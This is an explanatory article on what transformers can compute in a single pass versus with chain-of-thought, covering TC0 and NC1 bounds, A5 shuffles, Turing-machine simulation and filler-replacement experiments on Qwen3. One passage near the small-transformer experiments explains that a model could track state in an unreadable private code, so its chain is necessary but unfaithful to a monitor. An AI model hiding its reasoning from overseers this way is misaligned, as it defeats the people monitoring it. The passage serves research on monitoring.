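# Can chain-of-thought reasoning and sampling overcome the computational limits of language models on formal tasks?

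## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer goes through the same fixed number of calculation stages for every token it produces, however hard the problem is. Researchers use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they require, to derive limits on what the network can compute in one pass through these stages. Models can get around some of these limits by writing down intermediate steps before they answer. It is less clear how much this helps, and how much extra computation it takes, on formal tasks, meaning tasks with an exact definition, a checkable answer and a size n that can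 grow.

Suppose five cups are in a row, A B C D E, and a model receives a list of three shuffles. The first shuffle moves the first cup to third place and shifts the second and third cups forward one place, giving B C A D E. The second does the same to the last three cups, giving B C D E A. The third swaps the first two cups and also the last two, giving C B D A E. The order of the shuffles matters. If the first two were exchanged, the row after them would be B D A E C instead of B C D E A.

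If the model must answer at once, it has to produce the final order without writing any intermediate steps. If it can write out its steps, it writes B C A D E, then B C D E A, then C B D A E, and each line depends only on the previous line and one shuffle. The difference hardly matters for three shuffles. For three thousand, writing out the steps means repeating the same simple operation, while answering at once requires the network to combine all the shuffles within its fixed number of stages. Researchers call this kind of task state tracking and are still building tests for it, including *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026).

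### From a sequence to a token, and back

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the calculation in a form that suits proofs. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, by adding one vector that depends on which token it is to another that depends on its position. This is called the embedding. A stack of L layers then transforms the vectors, and each layer has two parts.

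Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position i, the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, using three matrices learned in training. It scores every pair of positions by s(i, j) = q(i)·k(j) / √d′, where d′ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one, and the result at i is the weighted sum of the values. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, attention at position i can use only that position and earlier ones. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each part adds its output to the position's existing vector.

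After the last layer, the vector at the final position is converted into a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. One run through the layers is called a single pass.

A longer input makes this calculation wider but no deeper. Doubling the number of tokens doubles the number of positions, which the hardware can process in parallel, but the number of sequential layers stays at L. This design is useful in training, when the whole text is already available and the network can learn to predict every word in parallel. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) explains that this parallelism made very large models practical to train. The advantage disappears when the model generates new text, because it must produce each word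 before it can start the next.

Writing one token at a time also lets the model do more computation in sequence. Each new token joins the end of the input, and the whole stack of layers runs again on the longer sequence. The tokens that a model writes between the input and its answer are its chain of thought. A model with 48 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before a one-token answer has gone through 1,001 × 48 = 48,048 layers in sequence, where an immediate answer would have used 48. But only the token itself passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries under 17 bits.

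Theorems about transformers also need assumptions about numerical precision. Unlimited precision would let a model store an enormous amount of information in one number, which no real machine can do. With a constant number of bits, a model cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the usual compromise, log precision, in which the number of bits grows in proportion to log n. Some proofs also replace softmax with hard attention, which reads only the highest-scoring position or positions and is easier to analyse, although deployed models do not use it.

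### Three ways to compute more

Writing longer chains is the oldest approach. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google trained models to write intermediate results, such as the carries in a long addition, on what they called a scratchpad. In 2022 another Google team introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They found that a suitable prompt was often enough to make models write step-by-step solutions, and that models then solved problems that had seemed beyond them. *Chain of Thought Explained*, from the Canadian research institute Amii, describes the practical advantage as more computation per answer without the expense and extra data of training a bigger model. From late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, developers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, to produce reasoning models. These write long chains without being prompted to and, as the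 web guide *Chain of Thought* notes, check their own work along the way.

Other methods add computation that nobody can read. A developer can append filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which carry no information about the problem but give the layers more positions to compute on. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. In latent thought, the model passes on intermediate results as hidden vectors instead of compressing them into a token. Filler tokens that are all present from the start make a single pass wider, while loops make it deeper.

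The remaining method is to draw many samples. The software runs the model repeatedly on the same input, choosing tokens randomly, and then picks one answer by majority vote or with a checker. The runs are independent, so they can happen in parallel, and none involves a longer sequence of steps than a single run would.

### Parity, word problems and reachability

Theorists and experimenters compare these methods on a few standard tasks. One is parity, which means deciding whether a string of n bits has an even number of 1s. The string 1011 has three, so the answer is no. Someone reading the string from left to right needs to remember only one bit, which flips at each 1.

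The word problem generalises the cups example. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, and a "word" is a sequence of them. The task is to compute the product of n operations from the group. For shuffles, the product is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole sequence. The group of most interest is A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. All the shuffles in the example above belong to it. Allowing odd numbers of swaps as well gives all 120 rearrangements, the group S5. Parity is also a word problem, for the group whose only two operations are "flip" and "leave alone".

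The difference in size affects how to interpret accuracy scores. A random guess is right half the time on parity but only 1/60 of the time, about 1.7%, on A5. A score of 55% could therefore be barely better than guessing on parity, while on A5 it means the model has learned much of the structure.

A directed graph is a set of nodes with one-way arrows between them. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether such a graph has a path from one given node to another. A simple procedure marks the starting node, then marks every node that an arrow from a marked node points to, and repeats this step until there are no new nodes to mark. On a graph of n nodes, this can take up to n − 1 rounds.

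### Circuits and complexity classes

Statements about such tasks describe growth, using the symbols O and Ω. The statement f(n) = O(g(n)) means that f grows no faster than g, up to a constant factor. Formally, there are positive constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) whenever n ≥ n₀. Ω replaces ≤ with ≥, so it means that f grows at least as fast as g, up to a constant factor. For example, a chain of 5n + 40 tokens is both O(n) and Ω(n). "Polynomial" means O(nᵏ) for some fixed k. Logarithms grow very slowly. In base 2, log n is 10 when n = 1,024 and about 20 when n is a million.

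A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way from an input to the output. Depth is roughly the time a calculation takes when every step that can run in parallel does. Each input length needs its own circuit, so theorists study families of circuits, usually requiring that an efficient procedure can produce the circuit for any input length. One can turn a transformer into a circuit by building a small circuit for each part of each layer and connecting them. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the circuit's depth. For a single pass with log precision, this construction gives circuits in the class TC0.

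The classes that matter here run from very weak to very strong.

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. Detecting two ones in a row is an example: one AND gate for each neighbouring pair, then a single OR.
- TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Parity belongs here. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether a string has at least k ones. Exactly k ones means that the test for k succeeds and the test for k + 1 fails, and an OR over all odd k then detects an odd count. The depth is the same for every n.
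- NC1 allows only gates with at most two inputs but lets the depth grow as O(log n). The word problem for A5 is the standard example. A circuit can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, so that 1,024 shuffles become 512, then 256, and after ten rounds a single one.
- P contains everything solvable in polynomial time, for instance working out the output of a given circuit on a given input. Reachability is in P too, and is at least as hard as anything in NC1.
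- NP contains the problems whose solutions one can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow offers an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch: find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. For finding one, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

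Each class contains the one before it:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ P ⊆ NP

In the 1980s David Barrington proved that any NC1 circuit can be simulated by a program that shuffles five objects, as in the cups example. *Topology inside NC¹* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) describes how these programs work. Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one permutation if the bit is 0 and another if it is 1. The answer is whether a marked object ends up where it started.

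Two shuffles, a and b, can imitate an AND gate on bits x and y. The list applies a if x is 1, applies b if y is 1, undoes a if x is 1, and undoes b if y is 1. If either bit is 0, everything cancels. If both are 1, a b a⁻¹ b⁻¹ remains, which changes the row whenever the order of a and b matters. Each level of a circuit multiplies the length of the list by four, so a circuit of depth c·log₂ n becomes a list of at most 4^(c·log₂ n) = n²ᶜ shuffles, which is still polynomial. In many groups, called solvable groups, the remaining shuffle has no effect after a few levels. A5 is the smallest group that is not solvable. Word problems for solvable groups, including parity, are in TC0. The word problem for A5 is complete for NC1, so a TC0 circuit family for it would yield TC0 circuits for everything in NC1.

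### What is proved and what is believed

Among neighbouring classes in the chain above, only AC0 and TC0 have been proved different. TC0 contains majority and parity, and no AC0 circuit family computes either. The other inclusions could in principle all be equalities. Kolaitis and Sengupta (August 2026) list whether TC0 equals P as an open question. NC1 lies between the two, so a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have settled it.

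Whether TC0 differs from NC1 was described as open in August, but this is worth rechecking because AI systems have proved new results since then. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection from the company's AI-generated results up to 7 October, has 40 families of papers in theoretical computer science, and none of the headings reports a separation of TC0 from NC1. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Allender and colleagues point out a basic obstacle, which is that nobody can yet rule out that certain constant-depth circuits that seem weaker than TC0 could solve every problem solvable in exponential time, at least if the circuits for different input lengths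 need not follow a common rule.

Most theorists nevertheless believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and that P is smaller than NP. Such beliefs are usually reasonable but have been wrong before. The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying logical formulas with n variables, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that beats this bound, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) called the hypothesis "toast". In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raising it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. A limit on transformers that rests on AC0 is unconditional. One that rests on TC0 ≠ NC1, as the limit for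 the cups does, would no longer follow if the two classes turned out to be equal, though that seems unlikely.

Even when they rely on no unproved conjectures, results about growing n don't settle what happens at any one size. Suppose that a single layer could merge neighbouring pairs of shuffles. Ten layers would then handle 1,024 shuffles and thirty would handle a billion, more than any model will ever receive. The same network would still count as unable to solve the word problem, because it would fail on some longer list. Conversely, an O(n) procedure with a huge constant factor may be useless at every practical size. Impossibility results also concern perfect performance on all inputs. A transformer might still do "just fine" on special cases, as the computer scientist Daniel Hsu told Quanta Magazine.

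### Expressivity, learnability and cost

Whether a transformer can do a task is easily confused with whether a particular model does it. Expressivity concerns what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. For the cups, a proof of expressivity would give weights that update the row correctly, one shuffle per written line. Learnability concerns whether training finds such weights from a random start and a limited set of examples. A model trained on lists of 20 shuffles might have learned the general procedure, or something that fails at 40.

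Multiplication shows how large the gap can be between what a transformer can compute and what ordinary training teaches it. University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* reports that models with ordinary fine-tuning got less than 1% of products right, while another model reached 100% after training that began with written intermediate steps and gradually removed them. The researchers could read running sums from the successful model's internal vectors but not from the standard model's. A transformer can therefore multiply correctly without writing its steps, even though ordinary training did not produce one that does. So a model's poor score does not establish that its architecture is incapable of the task.

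Once a model has a procedure, it still needs enough computation to run it. Theorists treat the number of written steps as a resource, much like time or memory. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) defines CoT(r(n)) as the class of problems that transformers can decide with O(r(n)) steps on inputs of length n. With ordinary attention, computation grows faster than the number of tokens, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. A chain of T tokens involves on the order of T² comparisons in each layer, so a chain ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. Tracking three thousand cup shuffles is practical if the model writes one order per shuffle. But if a task's shortest workable chain grows as n³, doubling the input makes the chain eight times as long, and a proof that the chain exists may then be of little practical use. William Merrill, who proved several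 of the main theorems about chains with Ashish Sabharwal, told Quanta Magazine that writing out steps "might not be the most economical way" past the limits of a single pass.

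## What can a transformer compute without writing intermediate steps?

A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps makes a single pass through its layers, which a TC0 circuit can reproduce. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published this result for log-precision transformers in 2023. In their proof, they go through the calculation layer by layer and check how many gates in a row each operation needs. Kolaitis and Sengupta illustrate the method with a 2022 paper by Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank.

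### From layers to gates

With log precision, every number inside the model has at most c·log₂ n bits for some constant c, so it has at most 2^(c·log₂ n) = nᶜ possible values. Any function of one such number fits into a table with polynomially many rows. A circuit can implement the table with one AND gate per row, which recognises that row's input, and one OR gate per output bit. Tables for functions of two or three numbers are also polynomial in size, with a larger exponent. Constant-depth circuits without majority gates can therefore multiply two entries, exponentiate a score, divide, and replace a negative number with zero.

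Long sums are harder. The result of attention at position i is

Σⱼ exp(s(i, j))·v(j) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)),

where j runs over the positions that i can attend to. Both sums have up to n terms, and a table for a function of n numbers would have exponentially many rows. No other arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates can do the job in constant depth either, because the last binary digit of a sum of n bits is their parity, and parity is not in AC0. Majority gates can do it. They count the ones in each binary column of the n numbers, much as they do for parity. That leaves about log n short numbers, which ordinary gates can add in constant depth.

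The circuits for different positions run in parallel, so they add size but no depth. Stacking L layers multiplies the depth by L. If one layer needed a depth of 30, a model with 48 layers would need 1,440, whether the input had ten tokens or a million. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) choose the output token at random by adding up the token probabilities in a fixed order and taking the first token at which the running total exceeds a random number, which adds only constant depth.

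### Attention and precision

The class changes with the kind of attention and the number of bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known bounds:

| Attention | Bits per number | A single pass lies in | Can such transformers compute everything in the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, reading one position | Unlimited | AC0 | No |
| Softmax, or hard with averaging over ties | Constant | AC0 | Yes, if the vectors may grow polynomially with n |
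| Softmax, or hard with averaging over ties | O(log n) | TC0 | Yes, on the same condition |

These theorems concern encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. A decoder masks some of the attention scores, and a circuit can simulate this just as easily.

Hard attention that reads only one position does not average, so it needs no majority gates. Unlimited precision does not help it, because the vectors can take only polynomially many values, however many digits each value has. With one attention mechanism per layer, each vector combines at most two input tokens after the first layer (its own and the one it read), four after the second, and 2^L after L layers. Which tokens these are depends on the input, but for a fixed L there are only polynomially many combinations of tokens and positions. A circuit can therefore give every possible value a short label and use tables again.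 Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity, which also follows from this bound.

With a constant number of bits, the weight 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough, so the model can no longer count over the whole input. Deployed models use fixed-size number formats, so strictly speaking the AC0 bound applies to them. But log₂ n is only about 20 for a million tokens, so log precision is probably the more useful assumption at the input lengths models handle in practice.

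Whether a transformer can compute parity in a single pass depends on its numerical precision. At constant precision it cannot, and even on random strings its accuracy approaches one half as the input length n grows. Neither result depends on an unproved conjecture. At log precision, some transformer can compute parity for every n, although this does not guarantee that a model will learn to do so.

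### Shuffles and graphs

If a log-precision transformer gave the right final order for every list of A5 shuffles in a single pass, the construction above would turn it into a family of TC0 circuits for the A5 word problem. That problem is complete for NC1, so TC0 would equal NC1. If the two classes are different, every fixed log-precision transformer that answers in a single pass gets at least one list wrong at infinitely many lengths.

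The same limit applies to reachability, because a graph can represent the shuffles. The graph has n + 1 columns of five nodes, one node for each place in the row of cups. Counting the columns from zero, each node in column i has an arrow to the place in column i + 1 where shuffle i + 1 moves the cup. In the example with five cups, cup A starts in place 1 and moves to places 3, 5 and 4, so the graph has a path from place 1 in the first column to place 4 in the last. Checking reachability for all 25 pairs of starting and final places recovers the whole order. Each arrow depends on a single shuffle, so a shallow circuit can build the graph, and 25 copies of a TC0 circuit for reachability would then solve the word problem.

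### The status of the assumption

Both limits depend on TC0 being smaller than NC1. He et al. still listed this as open in September 2026, and no later result appears to have settled it. Aaronson's post of 25 November 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reviews the lower bounds that AI systems had just proved, including one that fixes the exponent for matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4. Aaronson expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but none of the results he lists concerns TC0. The new bounds mostly show how much work a task requires, while separating TC0 from NC1 requires showing what polynomially many gates cannot do at constant depth. For instance, OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication also shows that certain networks need more than linear size to detect a repeated entry in a list, but a bound of this kind is far too weak to separate the classes. Go Check Yourself's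 *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) extends the bound to ordinary circuits and also constructs polynomial-size circuits for the task.

The question's absence from OpenAI's October results is weak evidence about its difficulty, because the system solved under 10% of the problems it received, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). The most closely related result in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is a proof that parity is not in QAC0, a quantum counterpart of AC0.

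In October, an algorithm from OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. A constant-depth circuit family for the cups problem would similarly refute TC0 ≠ NC1, but there is no particular sign of one.

### The ceiling of a task

A theorem that every shallow circuit fails on some input leaves open how often it fails. A model that was wrong on one list in a billion would satisfy it. He and colleagues therefore define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. For circuits C of depth at most d and size at most nˢ, the ceiling is

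shallowₙ(d, s) = sup Pr[C(x, r) = y(x)],

where the supremum is over all such circuits, x is a random input of length n, y(x) is the correct answer and r is a string of random bits that the circuit may use. The definition has to fix d and s in advance. At any single length, a large enough circuit could simply store every answer, and the ceiling would always be 1.

For A5, a shallow circuit's chance of giving the right answer is at most 1/60 plus a term that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, so it does essentially no better than guessing. Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola proved a closely related result in 2013. He and colleagues begin their version by disguising a list of shuffles. Given g₁, …, gₙ with product y, they choose random elements h₀, …, hₙ of A5 and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. In the product of the new list, each inner h cancels with its inverse, leaving h₀⁻¹yhₙ. Multiplying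 by h₀ on the left and hₙ⁻¹ on the right gives y.

The disguised list is completely random, whatever the original was. If some shallow circuit beat guessing by 1/nᵏ on random lists, one could run it on polynomially many disguises of the same list in parallel and tally the results with majority gates. A5 has no smaller structure that would let a wrong product produce nearly the same tally as the right one, so the tally identifies y with a tiny probability of error. The construction is still shallow, and fixing a good choice of random bits makes it correct on every list, which would put the A5 word problem in TC0. The bound holds for infinitely many n if TC0 ≠ NC1, and for all large n under a slightly stronger assumption.

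Changing the group or the distribution of inputs can raise the ceiling on accuracy. In S5, a shallow circuit can determine whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders and raises the ceiling to 1/60, compared with 1/120 for guessing. If almost every list of A5 shuffles contains at most three that move anything, a shallow circuit can locate them by counting and then multiply them. The ceiling then approaches 1, although the problem is just as hard in the worst case.

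### Three theorems about the chain

Running a fixed transformer a constant number of times in a row still gives a shallow circuit, because the depths add up to a constant. He and colleagues derive three theorems from this fact. All three hold regardless of how the model was trained, because training chooses the weights, and the limit applies to every circuit of the relevant depth and size, whatever its weights.

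Necessity concerns what happens when a model's chain is replaced with text that does not depend on it, such as dots, random tokens or the question repeated. The model then produces its final answer in one pass over the input and the replacement, so its accuracy cannot exceed the single-pass ceiling. The passes that produced the original chain don't help, because none of their results remain. A model that is always right on A5 with its original chain must therefore fall to about 1/60 accuracy.

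Depth concerns imitation. Suppose a shallow procedure looks at the input and writes a chain that resembles the model's. Let η be the average total variation distance between the two distributions of chains, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no chain can come from both. Handing the model the imitation changes its accuracy by at most η, and by Necessity its accuracy is then no higher than the ceiling. Hence

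accuracy with the chain − ceiling ≤ η.

For a model that is always right on A5, η is at least about 59/60 for large n, so no shallow procedure comes close to writing its chains. A shallow procedure can write a chain of constant length, so on such a task the chain must get longer as n grows, though the theorem does not give the rate. The same argument applies to a constant number of hidden steps.

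Locality requires that a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the input and the finished chain, because the model produces the answer in a single pass once the chain is complete. The cups example meets this requirement because the last line of the chain is the answer.

All of this holds even if no person can read the chain. A model could give the 60 orders arbitrary new names and track the shuffles in that code, and its chain would look like nonsense but still be indispensable. Not all the tokens have to contribute, either. If a shallow procedure can reconstruct part of the chain from the rest, that part does not count towards the Depth bound, so a long chain could be mostly padding around a few essential steps. The theorems also do not imply that a chain is faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the answer. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to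 monitor a model by reading its chain, because the computation must pass through the chain but may do so in a form that the reader misunderstands.

### Small transformers on tasks with known ceilings

He et al. trained small decoders with 2, 4 or 8 layers from scratch on four groups. Some models learned to write the running product after every element. Others had to answer without a chain of thought, but received the correct running product as a training target at every position, which is about as much help as training can give without a chain. Each evaluation used 10,000 new inputs.

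On A5, the models with a chain of thought reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to n = 128. Replacing the chain with dots, random tokens or a template lowered accuracy to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the 0.0167 expected from guessing. Models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also fell to about chance without their chains, scoring 0.709 to 0.804 with them at n = 32 and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

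The drop to guessing agrees with the Necessity theorem, but it is less of a test than it seems, because the models also fell to guessing on groups whose ceiling is 1. One of these is Z60, addition of whole numbers modulo 60, where a single pass could in principle find every answer. A model that has always had a chain to read may simply never learn to do without it. The models trained without a chain provide better evidence, since they had to use whatever a single pass offers:

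| Group | Guessing | Ceiling for large n | Accuracy without a chain at n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | about 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | about 1/4 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

A4 × Z5 combines the 12 even rearrangements of four objects with addition modulo 5. It is solvable, so a shallow circuit for it exists. The models learned only the part of the product that does not depend on the order of the elements. They got that part right at least 99.9% of the time and guessed among the four remaining candidates. The obstacle here was training, not the architecture, and the same could be true of any single failure on A5.

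The effect of depth points to a real limit on A5. The researchers measured the longest prefix over which a model without a chain of thought kept the running product at least 90% correct at every position. It was about 8 elements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. With two and four layers, it stayed at that level as the input grew. Each doubling of the layers made the prefix almost four times as long, though three points are too few to establish a law. It is also unclear where eight layers would level off, because the comparison stops at n = 128. At n = 256, the training budget was too small even for Z60. Still, a single pass can do a lot at moderate sizes, since eight layers were enough to track the product of over a hundred elements.

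In another experiment, four-layer models did no better than guessing when the chain recorded only every second running product, or fewer. They succeeded only when the chain had one step per element. The theorems do not predict so sharp a cut-off. Four layers can easily multiply two elements in one pass, and models of that size tracked about 30 elements when they had a target at every position. The shorter chains provided fewer intermediate targets during training, which is a likelier explanation for the failure than a limit on depth.

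### Open-weight reasoning models

The researchers also gave the A5 problem to Qwen3, a family of open-weight reasoning models that Alibaba released in 2025. The prompt described an object with 60 named orientations, stated where each rotation leads from each orientation, and gave a list of rotations. The models could write at most 2,048 tokens before answering, and each score comes from 200 problems. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.62 on lists of 4 rotations, 0.37 on 6, 0.29 on 8 and 0.04 on 16. When the researchers replaced its chain of thought with a neutral token repeated to the same length, it scored at most 0.02 on each of these list lengths.

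The ceiling cannot explain these failures. A two-layer network trained for the task tracks about eight elements in one pass, so a much deeper model that fails on four without a chain has not reached a limit of its architecture. Results on other groups confirm this. On Z60, where the ceiling is 1, Qwen3-32B's score with its chain fell from 0.60 at n = 4 to 0.01 at n = 16. Without the chain, the model was again guessing. He and colleagues had expected almost no drop on the solvable groups. Apparently the models work through the list step by step for every group, without using the shortcuts that some groups allow. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen3 relies on its chain for this kind of problem, not that the problem requires one.

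The same caution applies to ordinary mathematics. The team used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, to test Qwen3-32B and three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60, leaving between 0.13 and 0.33. The same replacement lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 0.82 on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American high-school competition, and by 0.69 on the 2025 edition. Losses this large make it implausible that the chains contribute nothing. But they measure only how much these models depend on their chains, and nobody knows how well another transformer could do on these benchmarks without one. A fixed set of problems has no size n that can grow, and a circuit could in principle store all 500 MATH-500 answers.

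When Qwen3-32B's chain of thought was cut off after the first 25%, the model solved 13.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, and the correct answer already appeared in the retained part for 15.8% of them. With 50% of the chain, these figures were 33.3% and 38.3%, and with 75% they were 60.0% and 68.3%. Once interrupted, the model seems to have mostly copied an answer it had already written and seldom finished the work in the final pass.

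Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045 in these four models, although one Qwen3-8B checkpoint with further reinforcement learning lost 0.09. Shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as removing the chain, though the answer still appeared intact in 33 to 45% of the shuffled chains. He and colleagues attribute this to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order, but their theory does not establish this explanation. They construct two transformers that write identical chains for A5 and are always right. Shuffling the tokens leaves the accuracy of one unchanged and reduces the other's almost to chance.

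## How much computing power does each written step add?

A transformer run for a fixed number of passes is still a shallow circuit, but a chain of thought can grow with the input. Theorists measure what a growing chain adds by comparing a transformer that writes one with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that works one step at a time. Their central result is that a transformer can carry out one Turing machine step for each token it writes.

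A Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head on one cell, and a state from a fixed list. At each step, a finite table of rules uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine the new state, the symbol to write, and the direction to move the head. TIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that such a machine, with any fixed number of tapes, can solve in O(t(n)) steps on inputs of length n.

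A transformer cannot overwrite a cell on a Turing machine's tape, because it can only add tokens to the end of its chain. *Attention is Turing-complete* (Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic, 2021) therefore has the model write down only the changes. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the head's move, and the model computes a cell's contents when it has to read that cell. This model had a separate encoder for the input, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) adapted the method to decoder-only models.

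### Parity on four bits

One example is a machine that decides whether a string has an even or odd number of ones. It starts on the first cell in the state Even and moves right. In each cell it replaces the bit with the parity of the bits read so far, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and its state changes to match. At the blank cell after the last bit, it steps left and enters the state Report. It then reads the symbol under the head and halts, answering "even" for 0 and "odd" for 1. A simpler machine could answer from its state, but this one has to reread a cell it has changed.

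On the input 1110, a transformer that simulates this machine writes six tokens before its answer:

| Step | State | Head position | Last write to that cell | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | 1 | None | 1 | Odd, 1, right |
| 2 | Odd | 2 | None | 1 | Even, 0, right |
| 3 | Even | 3 | None | 1 | Odd, 1, right |
| 4 | Odd | 4 | None | 0 | Odd, 1, right |
| 5 | Odd | 5 | None | Blank | Report, blank, left |
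| 6 | Report | 4 | Step 4 | 1 | Halt with "odd", 1, stay |

If no earlier step wrote to a cell, its symbol comes from the input. At step 6 the head returns to cell 4, where the input has a 0 but step 4 wrote a 1. A model that used the 0 from the input would wrongly answer "even".

### How attention reads the tape

The head's position is the sum of its moves, counting +1 for right, −1 for left and 0 for input tokens. Attention with equal scores produces an average instead, so the model gets h/i, where h is the sum and i is the number of positions averaged. The same head position can therefore give different values. Before step 4, four input tokens and three moves to the right average 3/7. Before step 6, the head is on the same cell, but four input tokens, four moves to the right and one to the left average 3/9.

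Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that subtracts a vector's mean and then rescales the vector to a fixed length. They apply it to the four numbers h/i, 1/i, −h/i and −1/i. The mean is already zero, and the rescaling cancels i:

φ(h) = (h, 1, −h, −1) / √(2h² + 2).

Both 3/7 and 3/9 now lead to the same vector, (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20. The product φ(h)·φ(k) equals 1 if h = k and is smaller otherwise, so hard attention with this product as its score selects the earlier steps at the same cell. An extra term in the score favours the most recent of them, and the model reads the symbol from that token. If no earlier step matches exactly, the machine's head has never visited the cell. The feed-forward part then looks up the new state, symbol and move in the machine's finite table of rules.

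All of this takes a fixed number of layers, however long the tape is. Simulating a machine that runs for t steps therefore takes t tokens, plus one for each symbol of its output.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

Chains whose length grows only logarithmically with the input length n add nothing beyond TC0. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* with a circuit that tries every possible chain at once. With a vocabulary of two symbols, there are 2ᵀ chains of length T. The circuit checks them all in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would produce after the preceding tokens. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. If T = c·log₂ n, there are only nᶜ chains, so the circuit has polynomial size and constant depth. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens raises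 the exponent to about 16.6c, which makes the circuit enormous in practice but still polynomial in size.

Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only that any problem solvable with a chain of O(log n) steps can also be solved by a Turing machine with logarithmic memory. The problems such a machine can solve include all of TC0 and possibly more. A chain for A5 shuffles must get longer as n grows, as He and colleagues showed, and the argument of Li and colleagues implies that O(log n) tokens are not enough for these shuffles unless TC0 equals NC1.

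A chain of linear length is enough for every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape that reads its input once from left to right. The chain lists the states the automaton passes through. At each step, attention fetches the previous state and the next input symbol, and the feed-forward part looks up the new state. An input of n symbols takes n + 1 steps, the last of which gives the answer. Keeping track of A5 shuffles needs an automaton with 60 states, one for each possible order of the cups. This task is the clearest example of what a chain adds, because a single pass cannot do it for every n if TC0 and NC1 differ. Guhao Feng and colleagues had proved a similar advantage in 2023 for one problem in modular arithmetic.

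Transformers with chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P. The Turing machine simulation shows that they can solve every problem in P, and they can't solve any others because an ordinary computer can run a transformer for polynomially many steps in polynomial time. For example, a Turing machine can solve graph reachability in O(n²) steps, so a chain of O(n²) tokens is enough, though a shorter one may exist. Chains of polynomial length can't solve NP-hard problems unless P = NP.

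### Where the square comes from

Merrill and Sabharwal bound the power of a chain of t(n) steps from both sides:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²),

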